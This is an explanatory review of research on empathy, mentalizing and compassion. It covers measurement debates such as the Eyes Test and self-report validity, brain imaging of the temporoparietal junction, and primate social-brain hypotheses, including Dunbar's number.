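# The neuroscience of empathy, social cognition and prosocial motivation

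## What do empathy, theory of mind and compassion mean, and how are they measured?

In everyday English, empathy covers several responses to other people's feelings: catching them, sharing them, working them out and caring about them. Psychologists place these responses within social cognition, the mental processes by which people and other animals perceive, interpret and predict one another. They use "prosocial behaviour" to mean action that benefits someone else, whatever its motive. Philosophers, developmental psychologists and primatologists had studied these subjects for decades before many neuroscientists joined them around 2000. Much of the debate since then has been about whether understanding a mind and caring about it are separate abilities and, if so, what connects them. Researchers need separate terms for the two to settle this question.

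### One scene, five responses

A woman sits weeping at her desk, and a colleague, Daniel, comes back from lunch.

Emotional contagion means catching another's emotional state without necessarily knowing that it came from them. Someone who half hears sobbing through a partition, feels low for an hour and blames the weather has experienced only emotional contagion. The neuroscientist Tania Singer treats contagion as a precursor of empathy that young children and many animals show. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, includes forms that need no thought, such as contagion of pupil size and of stress hormones.

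Affective empathy adds knowledge of the source. Daniel feels something like her sadness and knows that it is hers. Singer restates a definition that she and Frédérique de Vignemont proposed, which has four conditions. Daniel must be in an emotional state, it must resemble the other person's state, seeing or imagining that person's state must have caused it, and he must know that the other person is its source. Without the last condition, he has only contagion. Daniel can meet all four conditions and still misunderstand the feeling he shares, either by being wrong about why she is crying or by mistaking shame for grief, but he must at least know that the feeling is hers.

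Cognitive empathy means working out what another person feels, with or without feeling it too. It is the part of theory of mind that concerns emotions. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and using that ability is called mentalizing. Daniel might see at once that a colleague is upset about losing a promotion, feel nothing, and remember it for later use. *How We Know It Hurts*, a brain-imaging study of how people respond to written stories of suffering, points out that interrogators, as much as social workers, need to know whether someone is suffering.

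Compassion, which many papers call empathic concern, is concern for another person's welfare together with a wish to improve it. It does not require sharing the other person's emotion, since someone can feel warmth and worry toward a person in despair. Nor does it require understanding what is wrong; people comfort crying strangers without knowing why they are upset. Personal distress is self-focused discomfort at another person's suffering. Singer describes it as empathy so intense that the line between self and other blurs. That fits some cases, but someone may also dislike displays of emotion and want a person to stop crying without having felt any of that person's sadness.

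Leaving the room relieves distress as well as helping does, but it doesn't satisfy compassion. If Daniel stays and comforts her, an onlooker can't tell whether compassion or distress moved him, or whether he has any altruistic motivation, meaning that he wants her good for its own sake. An onlooker learns more if Daniel could easily leave but stays.

Perspective-taking, emotional contagion and empathic concern can each occur alone, but they seldom do. *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition* (Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of daily life by Depow and colleagues in which they occurred alone on only 5% of occasions. Everyday language may not distinguish the three because people rarely experience them separately.

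### An attempt to fix the vocabulary

Researchers have not consistently separated empathy from theory of mind. *Intersections and Divergences Between Empathizing and Mentalizing* collects definitions of empathy that differ on this point. The psychologist William Ickes treats empathy as a complex form of psychological inference, while Doris Bischof-Köhler requires a direct sharing of the other person's feeling. An interrogator who recognizes a suspect's feelings without sharing them would therefore have empathy only by Ickes's definition.

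This problem also affects how questionnaires are scored. *Empathy and Its Relationship With Social Functioning in Individuals at Ultra-High Risk*, a study of people at high risk of psychosis, groups empathic concern and personal distress together as "affective empathy". But in the sample used in *Empathic concern drives costly altruism*, scores on the two did not correlate. A group that scores high on the combined measure could therefore consist of warm people, easily frightened people, or a mixture. Another laboratory that measured only concern could get the opposite result without either having made a mistake.

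In response, François Quesque and Marcel Brass recruited a panel of researchers from fields ranging from neuroscience to philosophy. Of the 45 who agreed to take part, 43 signed the resulting paper, *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (Quesque, Apperly and colleagues, 2024). The panel members proposed definitions, looked for redundant or ambiguous terms, and voted. Ninety per cent accepted "mentalizing" as the general word for attributing mental states to oneself and others. For "empathy", 82.5% accepted the ability to experience others' affective states while keeping them distinct from one's own, which is affective empathy in the scene above. The panel advised replacing "cognitive empathy" with "mentalizing" (85% agreed) and using "theory of mind" only for mentalizing that uses folk-psychological rules, such as "mental states differ between agents" (80%).

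No definition won unanimous agreement, and Quesque and colleagues expect researchers to keep using the old terms out of habit. Most published research still uses "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states, and "cognitive empathy" for the part of that ability that concerns emotions. The lexicon also covers only the attribution of mental states, which is a bigger limitation for anyone studying what makes people help. It doesn't define compassion, personal distress or emotional contagion, so terms related to caring remain about as loosely defined as before.

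### The false-belief task

Theory of mind has a classic test. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used a version adapted from a puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

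The right answer is the basket. The test requires Sally's belief to be wrong because, if the marble stayed put, a child who had no idea that Sally has beliefs could still answer correctly by pointing to the marble. To say "basket", the child must set aside their own knowledge and answer from what Sally thinks. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child has followed the story.

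A child can fail the belief story for reasons other than trouble understanding minds. The story also requires memory, language and the ability to hold back the obvious answer. Checking for this requires a second task that is equally hard but doesn't require reasoning about beliefs. *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, an article in The Transmitter, describes one that Deborah Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally photographs an object, Anne moves the object, and the child has to say where it will be in the photograph. The photograph, like Sally's belief, is out of date. If a child passes the photograph story but fails the belief story, difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the failure.

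Nearly all healthy adults pass the Sally-Anne task, so it is of little use for ranking them. It also doesn't measure concern, because a child who correctly predicts that Sally will look in the empty basket may feel sorry for her or find it funny.

### Asking people about themselves

Researchers most often rank adults' empathy using self-report questionnaires. Davis (1980) built the Interpersonal Reactivity Index on the premise that empathy is a set of related but separate tendencies. People rate how well each of 28 sentences describes them, with seven sentences in each of four scales. The sample items below, some shortened, come from Eckerd College's *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* page.

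| Scale | Sample item | Nearest response in the office scene |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | "try to understand my friends better by imagining how things look from their perspective" | Cognitive empathy, as a habit |
| Empathic concern | "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me" | Compassion |
| Personal distress | "Being in a tense emotional situation scares me" | Personal distress |
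| Fantasy | when reading a story, imagining "how I would feel if the events in the story were happening to me" | None |

None of these scales is specific to affective empathy in the strict sense. The concern items are about feeling for people, and the distress items are about being upset near them. The perspective-taking items are about how often someone tries to see another's point of view. To measure whether the attempt succeeds, researchers need a test with right answers.

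### The Eyes Test and its right answers

The most popular of these tests is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. It has 36 black-and-white photographs of a pair of eyes, each with four words for mental states, and the test-taker picks the word that fits best. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, count more than 1,500 studies that have used it, in at least 39 languages.

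The test's weak point is how its correct answers were decided. The photographs came from magazines, so nobody had asked the people in them what they were feeling. The test's designers chose a word for each picture and tried it on panels of eight judges, keeping an item if at least five judges picked the intended word and no more than two picked the same wrong one. They then gave 40 items to 225 people and kept the 36 on which at least half chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose the same wrong one. A high score therefore means agreement with a British consensus of around 2001. In a later Chinese study, more than 60% of participants preferred a word scored as wrong for one picture, and the researchers changed the answer key.

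Even the consensus may depend a good deal on the four words offered. *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, in The Transmitter, describes a 2019 experiment in which people supplied their own word for each picture. Fewer than 10% of their answers were close in meaning to the official one, compared with about 70% correct in the usual multiple-choice format. One picture comes with the choices "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified". People who saw the same picture without the words rated its expression as positive on average, so test-takers who choose "distrustful", the official answer, may just be picking the least bad option.

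Higgins and colleagues also tested whether the 36 items all measure the same ability, using nine samples of 558 to 9,267 people. Adding the items up to a single score makes sense only if they do. A one-ability model fitted none of the samples well, and a model with separate abilities for positive, negative and neutral expressions did no better.

Murphy and Hall defended the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test in 2024, arguing that its critics had confused poor reporting of validity with poor validity and had given too little weight to how the scores relate to other measures. The critics replied in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test is unsubstantiated* (2024). *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* gives the defence some support, citing a respectable correlation of .49 between the Eyes Test and a test of understanding characters in a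 short story. But it also notes that Eyes Test scores depend strongly on vocabulary, and since both tests use words, vocabulary alone could explain the correlation. A low score by itself is weak evidence that someone cannot infer what others think or feel.

### Tests that use a real person's feelings

In empathic-accuracy tasks, which Ickes pioneered, the correct answers come from the person whose feelings are being judged. Researchers film someone talking about an emotional event, or two people in conversation. The person on film then watches the recording and reports what he or she was thinking and feeling at each point. Viewers watch the same recording and are scored on how closely their guesses match that report. This is much closer to what Daniel has to do in the office. However, people report their own feelings imperfectly, and some faces are easier to read than others. Sunahara and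 colleagues cite evidence that couples who read each other less accurately during a conflict are more satisfied with their relationship.

Other tasks measure both understanding and sharing with the same material. *Impaired empathy and increased anger following social exclusion in non-intoxicated opioid users* describes the Multifaceted Empathy Test, in which people see photographs of emotional scenes. In half of the blocks they pick the right emotion from four labels, and in the other half they rate from 1 to 9 how much they feel what the person feels. Singer's group built the EmpaToM task, which uses short films. They measure empathy by comparing responses to emotional and unemotional films, and mentalizing by comparing responses to questions about minds with responses to equally hard questions of plain reasoning. Singer reports that people's scores on the two measures did not correlate,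 so people who strongly shared others' feelings were no better than others at working out thoughts.

### Self-ratings against performance

Comparing questionnaires with tests can show whether people who say they understand others actually do. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants. Self-rated cognitive empathy accounted for about 1% of the variance in test performance, a correlation of roughly .1. At that correlation, about 53 in 100 people in the upper half on the questionnaire would also be in the upper half on the test, compared with 50 by chance. Ratings of affective empathy, which are not meant to predict this ability, predicted performance about as well.

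Random error explains little of the gap, even given the Eyes Test's problems. Such error lowers correlations, and the standard correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both reliabilities were .7, a correlation of .1 would rise to .14. If the test's reliability were only .5 and the other measure's stayed at .7, it would rise to .17. The correction cannot help, however, if a test reliably measures the wrong thing, such as vocabulary.

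Sunahara and colleagues tested more thoroughly for a link between self-rated empathy and performance. In three samples totaling 2,376 people, they separated perspective-taking from emotional contagion, and contagion of pleasant feelings from contagion of unpleasant ones. Their tasks ranged from naming expressions to empathic accuracy. They still found almost no link. How easily people identified their own emotions predicted performance better than how empathic they thought they were. One explanation they consider is that people who rate themselves "in general" rely on a belief about what they are like instead of recalling occasions when they guessed right or wrong. Newer work has found at most a small effect. *Introducing the Naturalistic Expression Labeling Task (NELT)*, which uses natural expressions instead of posed ones, reports that task performance has a reliable correlation of .12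 with cognitive empathy scores and a correlation of .37 with general cognitive ability.

Whether understanding and caring appear to be separate depends on the kind of measure. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, the same people completed a questionnaire and the Multifaceted Empathy Test. Their cognitive and affective empathy correlated at .42 on the questionnaire but at −.06, close to zero, on the test. The questionnaire correlation probably arises because people who like to think of themselves as empathic rate themselves higher on both, but a researcher with only the questionnaire would conclude that understanding and sharing go together. People who rated themselves as better at understanding others also reported sharing more of the feelings in the test's photographs (.25), but they were no better at naming those feelings.

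When a study measures "cognitive empathy" by questionnaire and reports that it predicts good nursing or bad behaviour, the finding is therefore about self-image rather than ability, though it may still be real and useful. Questionnaires are better suited to measuring concern and distress, because there are no correct answers to score against and the person is often the best available source, although people may still flatter themselves.

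### Whether people choose to empathise

Daniel may be able to share his colleague's sadness and still prefer to look at his phone. The Empathy Selection Task measures how willing people are to empathise. On each trial, people choose between two decks of cards with pictures of strangers. If they choose the "feel" deck, they try to feel what the person in the picture feels, and if they choose the "describe" deck, they describe the person objectively. *To empathize with a group or an individual?* summarises earlier research showing that most people avoid empathising with a single stranger and rate it as hard work. Compassion is not obviously more attractive. *Pandora's Box*, a journal column, describes a series of studies with an added compassion deck in which people again preferred, overall, to stay objective.

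Comparisons between individuals provide only weak evidence for the plausible idea that people avoid empathy because it takes effort. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, healthy participants gave the "feel" deck an average effort rating of 3.23 and the "describe" deck 2.35, but those who felt a larger difference did not reliably avoid the "feel" deck more. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* also found no correlation between effort and choice. Both samples were small, so the studies could have missed a moderate link.

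### Reading care and distress from the brain

Another alternative to questionnaires is to measure empathic feelings from brain activity. Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2017), in *Empathic care and distress*, played true stories of suffering to 66 people in a scanner and collected ratings of how much warm care and distress the stories aroused. They used these data to train two markers, one for care and one for distress. Each marker is a set of weights, one for each small volume of brain tissue, that converts a pattern of activity into a predicted rating. In people whose data were not used in training, the predictions correlated with the actual ratings at .59 and .63, and both markers predicted how much people then gave to charity.

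Ashar and colleagues report that care was more strongly associated with activity in the nucleus accumbens and medial orbitofrontal cortex, which also respond to rewards, while distress was more strongly associated with activity in regions for movement and bodily sensation. This is decent evidence that the two feelings are distinct in the brain, and Singer's group had already used training to separate empathy from compassion. The brain markers still depend on self-report because they were trained on people's ratings. But people were rating their feelings about a particular story, which they can judge better than their general character. Distress also predicted giving, and people sometimes give money to end a bad feeling.

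### What each brain method can show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the method behind these markers, tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It covers the whole brain of a healthy person at a resolution of a few millimetres and a few seconds. Researchers can use it to establish that activity in a region accompanies a task, but not that the task needs the region.

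Studies of people with brain damage help show whether a region is needed for an ability. If people who have lost the region no longer have the ability, the region probably contributed to it. But injuries often aren't confined to one region, patients are few, and brains reorganise. The amygdala study compared about 20 people with damage to the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe, with healthy people and a similar number of people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Including the last group is the usual safeguard, because it lets researchers separate the effects of amygdala damage from those of having any brain injury.

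Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses a coil held against the scalp to briefly disturb a patch of cortex. Researchers can test the same healthy person with and without the disturbance. The pulse reaches only tissue near the surface, so it can't target much of the circuitry for emotion, and its effects can spread along connections to other regions.

Single-neuron recording uses fine electrodes in animals, or in patients who already have electrodes implanted to treat epilepsy. It shows what an individual cell responds to and when, to within milliseconds. But it samples very few cells, and a cell that fires during an act may not cause it. In animals, researchers can also genetically modify chosen neurons to respond to light or a drug, then use that light or drug to switch them on or off. If a mouse stops tending its pups when the cells are silenced and starts again when they recover, the cells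 matter for tending. No other method gives such direct evidence of cause. But researchers see only the mouse's behavior, so they can't tell whether it cares about the pup or wants the squeaking to stop.

### Why reverse inference is weak

Many claims about empathy rest on an argument that runs backwards. A task activates region X; earlier studies found X active when people thought about beliefs; therefore people in this task were thinking about beliefs. This is reverse inference, and how much it is worth depends on what else activates X. In symbols, with M for mentalizing and A for activity in the region, Bayes' rule gives

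P(M | A) = P(A | M) P(M) / [P(A | M) P(M) + P(A | not M) P(not M)].

Suppose, hypothetically, that the region is active in 90% of tasks that involve mentalizing and 45% of tasks that do not, and that we put the chance of mentalizing at 30% before the scan. After seeing the activity, we should raise that chance to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.315), or about 46%. The task is still more likely not to have involved mentalizing, even though the region is active in nearly all tasks that do.

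The usual example is the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. It is regularly active when people think about beliefs. Singer lists rival accounts of its role. Some researchers think it infers mental states, others that it distinguishes self from other, and others that it has a much more general role in attention or in combining the senses. On the last account, TPJ activity could mean only that something caught the person's attention. Researchers can make the same mistake when interpreting overlap between the brain's responses to one's own pain and to the sight of another's.

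Reverse inference is stronger when researchers measure how selective a signal is. Ashar and colleagues did this in part, using ratings from a separate group of 200 people to check their markers against other feelings. The distress marker was specific to negative emotion. The care marker was associated with a mixture of pleasant and unpleasant feelings, so a high reading fits tenderness towards someone who is suffering but might also fit other bittersweet states.

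## Which brain regions represent other people's thoughts, and why did such brains evolve?

Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, adapted Zaitchik's photograph task for adults in a scanner to look for a brain region that deals specifically with beliefs. Much of the case for a belief region in the TPJ rests on their comparison.

### Belief stories and photograph stories

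In one belief story, John tells Emily that he owns a Porsche. He really owns a Ford, but Emily knows nothing about cars and believes him. Participants then choose the word that completes a sentence about what Emily thinks the car is. In one photograph story, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple to the ground while the film is developing. Participants then complete a sentence about where the apple is in the finished picture.

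Subtracting the brain activity during photograph stories from the activity during belief stories removes the activity due to reading, remembering and handling a wrong representation. The remaining activity is unlikely to be due to difficulty, because people took slightly longer to answer the photograph questions (2.8 seconds) than the belief questions (2.6 seconds).

The remainder could still be a response to people, since Emily appears in one story and nobody appears in the other. To check this, Saxe and Kanwisher added stories about a person's body (a girl who had always been the tallest in her class), about wants (parents planning a birthday picnic) and about objects (the solar system). In the 14 people who read every kind of story, the TPJ responded no more to stories about a person's body than to stories about objects, and it responded more to stories about wants than to either. The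 presence of a person therefore doesn't explain the TPJ's response, which also isn't limited to false beliefs.

Earlier teams found strong TPJ activity even during stories about people acting on true beliefs, and concluded that the region was not specific to theory of mind. Saxe and Kanwisher objected that someone reading that a man went to the shop for milk also thinks about what the man wanted and believed, so a region for thinking about minds should be active.

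Mitchell (2008) pointed out in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind* that, oddly, half of the questions in this comparison are about reality. In one "belief" story, Dina pays hundreds of dollars for a ring with a red stone at a shop where all the jewels are glass, and the question is whether the stone is glass or ruby. Readers can answer that without considering what Dina believes. Yet when Mitchell analysed the two kinds of question separately, he found no significant difference between them in any of the regions he studied. Perhaps readers keep track of characters' beliefs without being asked to, or perhaps belief stories differ from photograph stories in some other way, such as how much the people in them move. Saxe and Kanwisher had unpublished data against movement as the explanation, since a film of someone walking produced a much weaker TPJ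 response than belief stories did.

### The mentalizing network

*Relational vs representational social cognitive processing*, a meta-analysis of imaging studies, found that belief tasks consistently activated the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) on both sides of the brain, the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC, the inner surface of the frontal lobe), the precuneus (on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, towards the back) and the temporal lobes as far forward as their tips, the temporal poles. Saxe and Kanwisher also found activity in part of the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove on the side of the temporal lobe. Together these regions make up the mentalizing network.

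Researchers also use tasks other than belief stories to get people to mentalize. Matthias Schurz and colleagues sorted the imaging studies into six types of task for a 2014 meta-analysis, *Fractionating theory of mind*. It covered 73 studies with 1,241 participants, according to *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* (Schurz and Perner, 2015) describes an example of each type.

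| Type of task | What participants do | Comparison task |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Say what Emily thinks John's car is | Say what an outdated photograph shows |
| Trait judgement | Decide whether "nervous" could describe David | Decide whether "sundried" could describe a grape |
| Strategic game | Choose to cooperate with or cheat another person | Play the same game against a computer |
| Social animation | Watch two triangles move like a mother and child | Watch triangles move at random |
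| Mind in the eyes | Pick a word for the mental state in a pair of eyes | Say whether the eyes are a man's or a woman's |
| Rational action | Predict what a prisoner will do after breaking his window bars | Predict what a rolling ball will do |

All six types produced activity in the upper part of the mPFC and in the rear part of the TPJ on both sides. Activity elsewhere varied by type. For instance, an area just above the TPJ responded to false beliefs and trait judgements but not to the other four.

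Schurz and Perner then used these results to test nine theories of what the regions do. When a prediction failed, it was usually because a region was active in a task for which the theory gave it no role. Saxe's own theory, that the right TPJ represents states with a content that can be true or false, fit five task types well but not the eyes task, because someone can judge that a pair of eyes looks concerned without any idea what the concern is about. The theories that predicted best were also the vaguest. For example, the proposal that the upper mPFC is involved in all reflection on mental states fits every task in the table, but it comes close to restating the finding.

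The tasks also differ in how much feeling they involve. *A Quantitative Review of Brain Activation Maps* (Kranewitter and Schurz, 2025) used three groups of tasks that an earlier analysis had formed by similarity of brain activity. The mentalizing group contained tasks about false beliefs, traits and strategic games. The empathy group contained tasks that involve watching or sharing pain and emotion, and its activity centred on the insula (a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain) and on areas for attention, movement and bodily sensation. This group also included the Eyes Test, although it was designed to test theory of mind. An intermediate group, which included the moving triangles and judgements about emotions in context, had features of both patterns.

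Kranewitter and Schurz compared these maps with one from 64 studies of live interaction, in which people played games of trust, fairness or exclusion, or decided whether to donate. None of the studies told participants to mentalize or empathize. About half of the live-interaction map lay inside at least one of the other maps. It shared 842 voxels (the small volumes that make up a brain scan) with the mentalizing map, mostly in the mPFC, TPJ and precuneus, and 479 with the empathy map, mostly in the insula.

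So live encounters seem to engage both the regions for understanding and the regions for feeling, but this is weaker evidence of shared feeling than it looks. The insula was more active in bad interactions than in good ones, and a player who has just received an insulting offer has feelings of his own. Kranewitter and Schurz note that regions for emotion probably also process what the player stands to gain or lose. The overlap in the insula could therefore reflect the player's own annoyance rather than any sharing of another person's emotion.

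### Damage, stimulation and single cells

None of this shows that people need these regions to understand beliefs. Dana Samson, Ian Apperly and colleagues tested this in *Left temporoparietal junction is necessary for representing someone else's belief* (2004) and found that patients with damage to the left TPJ failed false-belief tasks, including a version that put little demand on language and on suppressing one's own knowledge. But in a 2007 follow-up, Apperly's group found that such patients also had trouble with closely matched photograph tasks. The left TPJ may therefore help with representations in general, mental or not.

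There is less evidence about the right TPJ, the region about which Saxe made the strongest claims. When Mitchell wrote, nobody had published a test of how damage there affects social cognition. Clinicians knew such damage mainly as a cause of spatial neglect, in which patients fail to notice things on their left.

Liane Young, Saxe and colleagues (2010) applied magnetic stimulation to people's right TPJ and asked them to judge stories like that of Grace, who puts what she believes is poison in a friend's coffee when it is really sugar. *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation reduces the role of beliefs in moral judgments* reports that people judged such failed attempts more leniently after this stimulation than after stimulation of a nearby control site. The natural explanation is that Grace's belief counted for less and the harmless result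 for more. The samples were small, though. People also still mostly thought that Grace had done wrong, so the stimulation had at most weakened their use of her belief.

Recordings from single cells are far more detailed. In *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) recorded from 212 neurons in the upper mPFC of 11 people. The participants were having surgery for motor disorders such as Parkinson's disease, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single neurons linked to social reasoning identified for first time* (2021). They listened to short stories and answered questions about them. In one story, you and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and you move the jar to a cupboard. The participants were asked where Tom thinks the jar is. The comparison story involved a photograph of the jar.

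Of the 212 neurons, 42 responded differently to questions about someone's belief than to questions about physical things. A computer model could use the combined activity of those cells to identify the kind of question 83% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The activity of 49 neurons distinguished false beliefs from true ones with 78% accuracy. Only 11 of the 49 also distinguished outdated physical facts from current ones, so most were not simply responding to a mismatch between past and present.

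The team also changed what Tom knew. In some stories he watched through a window as you moved the jar, so the jar moved just as before but his belief was true. The neurons still distinguished his true belief from a false one (77%). They did not distinguish whether the participant's own imagined belief was true or false (49%), but other cells carried that information.

Jamali and colleagues also found that the cells' activity correlated with performance. It distinguished true from false beliefs 72% of the time when participants answered correctly, but only 56% when they answered wrongly. This correlation doesn't show that the activity affected their answers. The team later reconstructed the electrode positions and found that they were further back than first reported, near or outside the regions usually linked to theory of mind in brain scans. The recordings are therefore good evidence that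 neurons in the human frontal lobe carry information about other people's beliefs, but poor evidence about what the mPFC hotspot in imaging studies does.

### Beliefs or attention in the right TPJ

The main alternative to the belief account is based on neglect, in which damage to the right TPJ makes people miss things on one side. This suggests that the region may redirect attention. The strong version, which *What gets the attention of the temporo-parietal junction?* (2010) calls the attention hypothesis, holds that attention fully explains why belief tasks activate the region. On this view, a reader who knows that the car is a Ford must shift attention from that fact to Emily's mistake.

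Mitchell tested for overlap by giving 20 people both a theory-of-mind task and an attention task in one session. In the attention task, an arrow pointed to one of two boxes. An asterisk then appeared in that box on three-quarters of trials and in the other box on the rest, and people pressed a key to show where it was. They took 409 milliseconds to respond when the arrow was misleading, compared with 354 when it was accurate. Misleading arrows also raised activity in the part of the right TPJ that had responded more to belief stories than to photograph stories. The mPFC and precuneus showed no such effect. Because the attention task did not involve reasoning about beliefs, Mitchell concluded that the region is not selective for theory of mind.

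Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) replied in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*. Saxe, whose own claim was at stake, was one of them. They suspected that Mitchell's scans were too coarse to separate two neighbouring regions, since his voxels had about 14 times the volume of theirs. They scanned 21 people and, like Mitchell, found that the belief region as a whole responded more after misleading arrows. But individual voxels that responded to both tasks made up only 2% of the active voxels in the group, or 5% after they had matched the two regions for size. Activity for attention peaked 6 to 10 millimetres above the peak for belief.

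That measurement is better, but only 11 of the 21 people showed clear activity for both tasks, because the attention effect was weak. A gap of under a centimetre also does not rule out two groups of cells doing similar work on different material. Magnetic stimulation can't answer the question, since a pulse aimed at one spot is likely to disturb the other.

Schurz and Perner make a simpler argument against the strong attention hypothesis. A reader who knows that the apple is on the ground must also shift attention away from that fact to say what the photograph shows. If the belief and photograph stories both require this shift, subtracting the brain activity for one from the other should remove its effect, but a TPJ response remains. Attention could still explain part of that response if people have to shift it further for Emily's belief than for a photograph, but that would need evidence.

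An experiment without stories supports the same conclusion. In *Re-imaging the intentional stance* (Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues, 2020), 24 students played rock, paper, scissors in a scanner against four supposed opponents: a professional player, a person following a script, an intelligent computer program and a program following a script. Believing that an opponent, whether human or machine, was actively trying to win activated the TPJ on both sides, the precuneus, the right temporal pole and part of the medial frontal lobe. The opponents' behaviour can't explain the difference, because a computer chose all their moves at random. However, players may have paid closer attention to an active opponent, so the experiment doesn't entirely rule out attention as an explanation.

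The right temporoparietal junction probably contains a part that contributes something specific to thinking about minds, next to tissue that redirects attention. What that part contributes is less clear.

### Machiavellian intelligence

A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, so large brains presumably bring some benefit. Older explanations for them mostly involved tools and finding food. In 1966 Alison Jolly, who studied lemurs, suggested that social life came before primate intelligence and shaped it. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that apes seem cleverer than their daily search for food requires, and that their main mental challenge is dealing with one another. Unlike a fruit tree, a rival can learn an ape's habits and change its own behavior in response.

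The idea that social competition drove the evolution of intelligence usually takes its name from *Machiavellian Intelligence*, a 1988 collection edited by Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten. An animal that lives in a permanent group does better if it can outmanoeuvre the others, through alliances as well as tricks. As some animals become more cunning, the rest face harder competition, which favours still more cunning. In one of Byrne and Whiten's examples, a young baboon they called Paul came upon an adult female who had just dug up a plant's edible underground stem. He looked around and screamed as though she had attacked him. His mother, who outranked the female, chased her off, and Paul ate the food.

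Paul could have done this without knowing anything about his mother's beliefs. He might once have screamed from real fear in a similar situation and been left alone with another animal's food. Byrne and Whiten recognised that a single anecdote can't rule this out, so they gathered reports from many primatologists and looked for patterns. Byrne and Nadia Corp later compared 18 species in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004). Species with a larger neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, deceived one another more often, even after a correction for how much researchers had studied each species. This supports a link between neocortex size and social tactics, but an animal can learn tactics by trial and error without representing anyone's thoughts.

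The hypothesis also gives no reason to expect that understanding and concern evolved together. A baboon that predicts its rivals well can exploit them as easily as help them. If large brains evolved for competition, the motive to care needs a separate explanation.

### How Dunbar arrived at 150

Robin Dunbar turned the general idea into something measurable. On his social brain hypothesis, the number of relationships an animal can keep track of depends on its neocortex, so species with more neocortex should be able to live in larger groups. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), he measured each brain by its neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. He then regressed average group size on this ratio across some three dozen genera of primates, using logarithms of both. In a 1993 paper on humans he gave the line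 as

log₁₀ N = 0.093 + 3.389 log₁₀ C,

where N is group size and C is the neocortex ratio. The line accounted for about 76% of the variation. The human ratio is about 4.1, whose logarithm is 0.613. Multiplying by 3.389 and adding 0.093 gives 2.170, and the number with that logarithm is 148. This is the origin of "Dunbar's number", the claim that people can maintain stable relationships with about 150 others. Dunbar gave a 95% interval of 100 to 231, which popular accounts usually leave out.

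The calculation is fragile for two reasons. No other primate has a ratio as high as 4.1, so the prediction extends the line beyond the data. The line is also so steep that the formula would give 204 if the true human ratio were 10% higher and 103 if it were 10% lower.

Besides the regression, Dunbar pointed to clans and villages in small-scale societies, which averaged close to 150 people. He and Russell Hill later asked British households about their Christmas cards, and reported in *Social network size in humans* (2003) that a household's cards reached 153.5 people on average. But the number depends on how a relationship is defined. In *Comparing two methods for estimating network size* (2001), Christopher McCarty and colleagues used a looser definition, under which two people know each other if they recognise each other and have been in touch within two years. They estimated that Americans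 know about 290 people on average.

### Diet and the statistics of relatedness

In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham (2017) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with more than 140 species. They allowed for body size and for how closely the species were related. Chimpanzees and bonobos, for example, probably have similar brains because they inherited them from a common ancestor, so treating them as independent evidence would count one evolutionary event twice. With these corrections, diet predicted brain size but group size didn't. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same weight. Ripe fruit is scattered and seasonal, so finding it takes memory, and it also supplies more energy to run a brain.

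Dunbar and Susanne Shultz gave two replies to DeCasien and colleagues in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017). The first was that their own hypothesis concerns the neocortex, while DeCasien and colleagues had measured whole brains. This is a fair point, but the neocortex takes up most of the brain in many primates, so a strong effect on the neocortex ought to show up in the whole brain. The second reply is more interesting. A good diet may be what allows a species to sustain a large brain, while social life is what makes the large brain worth having. Neither a correlation between fruit-eating and brain size nor one between group size and brain size can distinguish these two roles.

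The data may not be good enough to choose between social and ecological explanations of primate brain size. In *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* (2017), Lauren Powell, Karin Isler and Robert Barton ran the same analyses on two large datasets. They found that brain size was linked to diet and home range size, with little sign of a link to group size. But their results differed between the datasets, even when they used the same species and variables.

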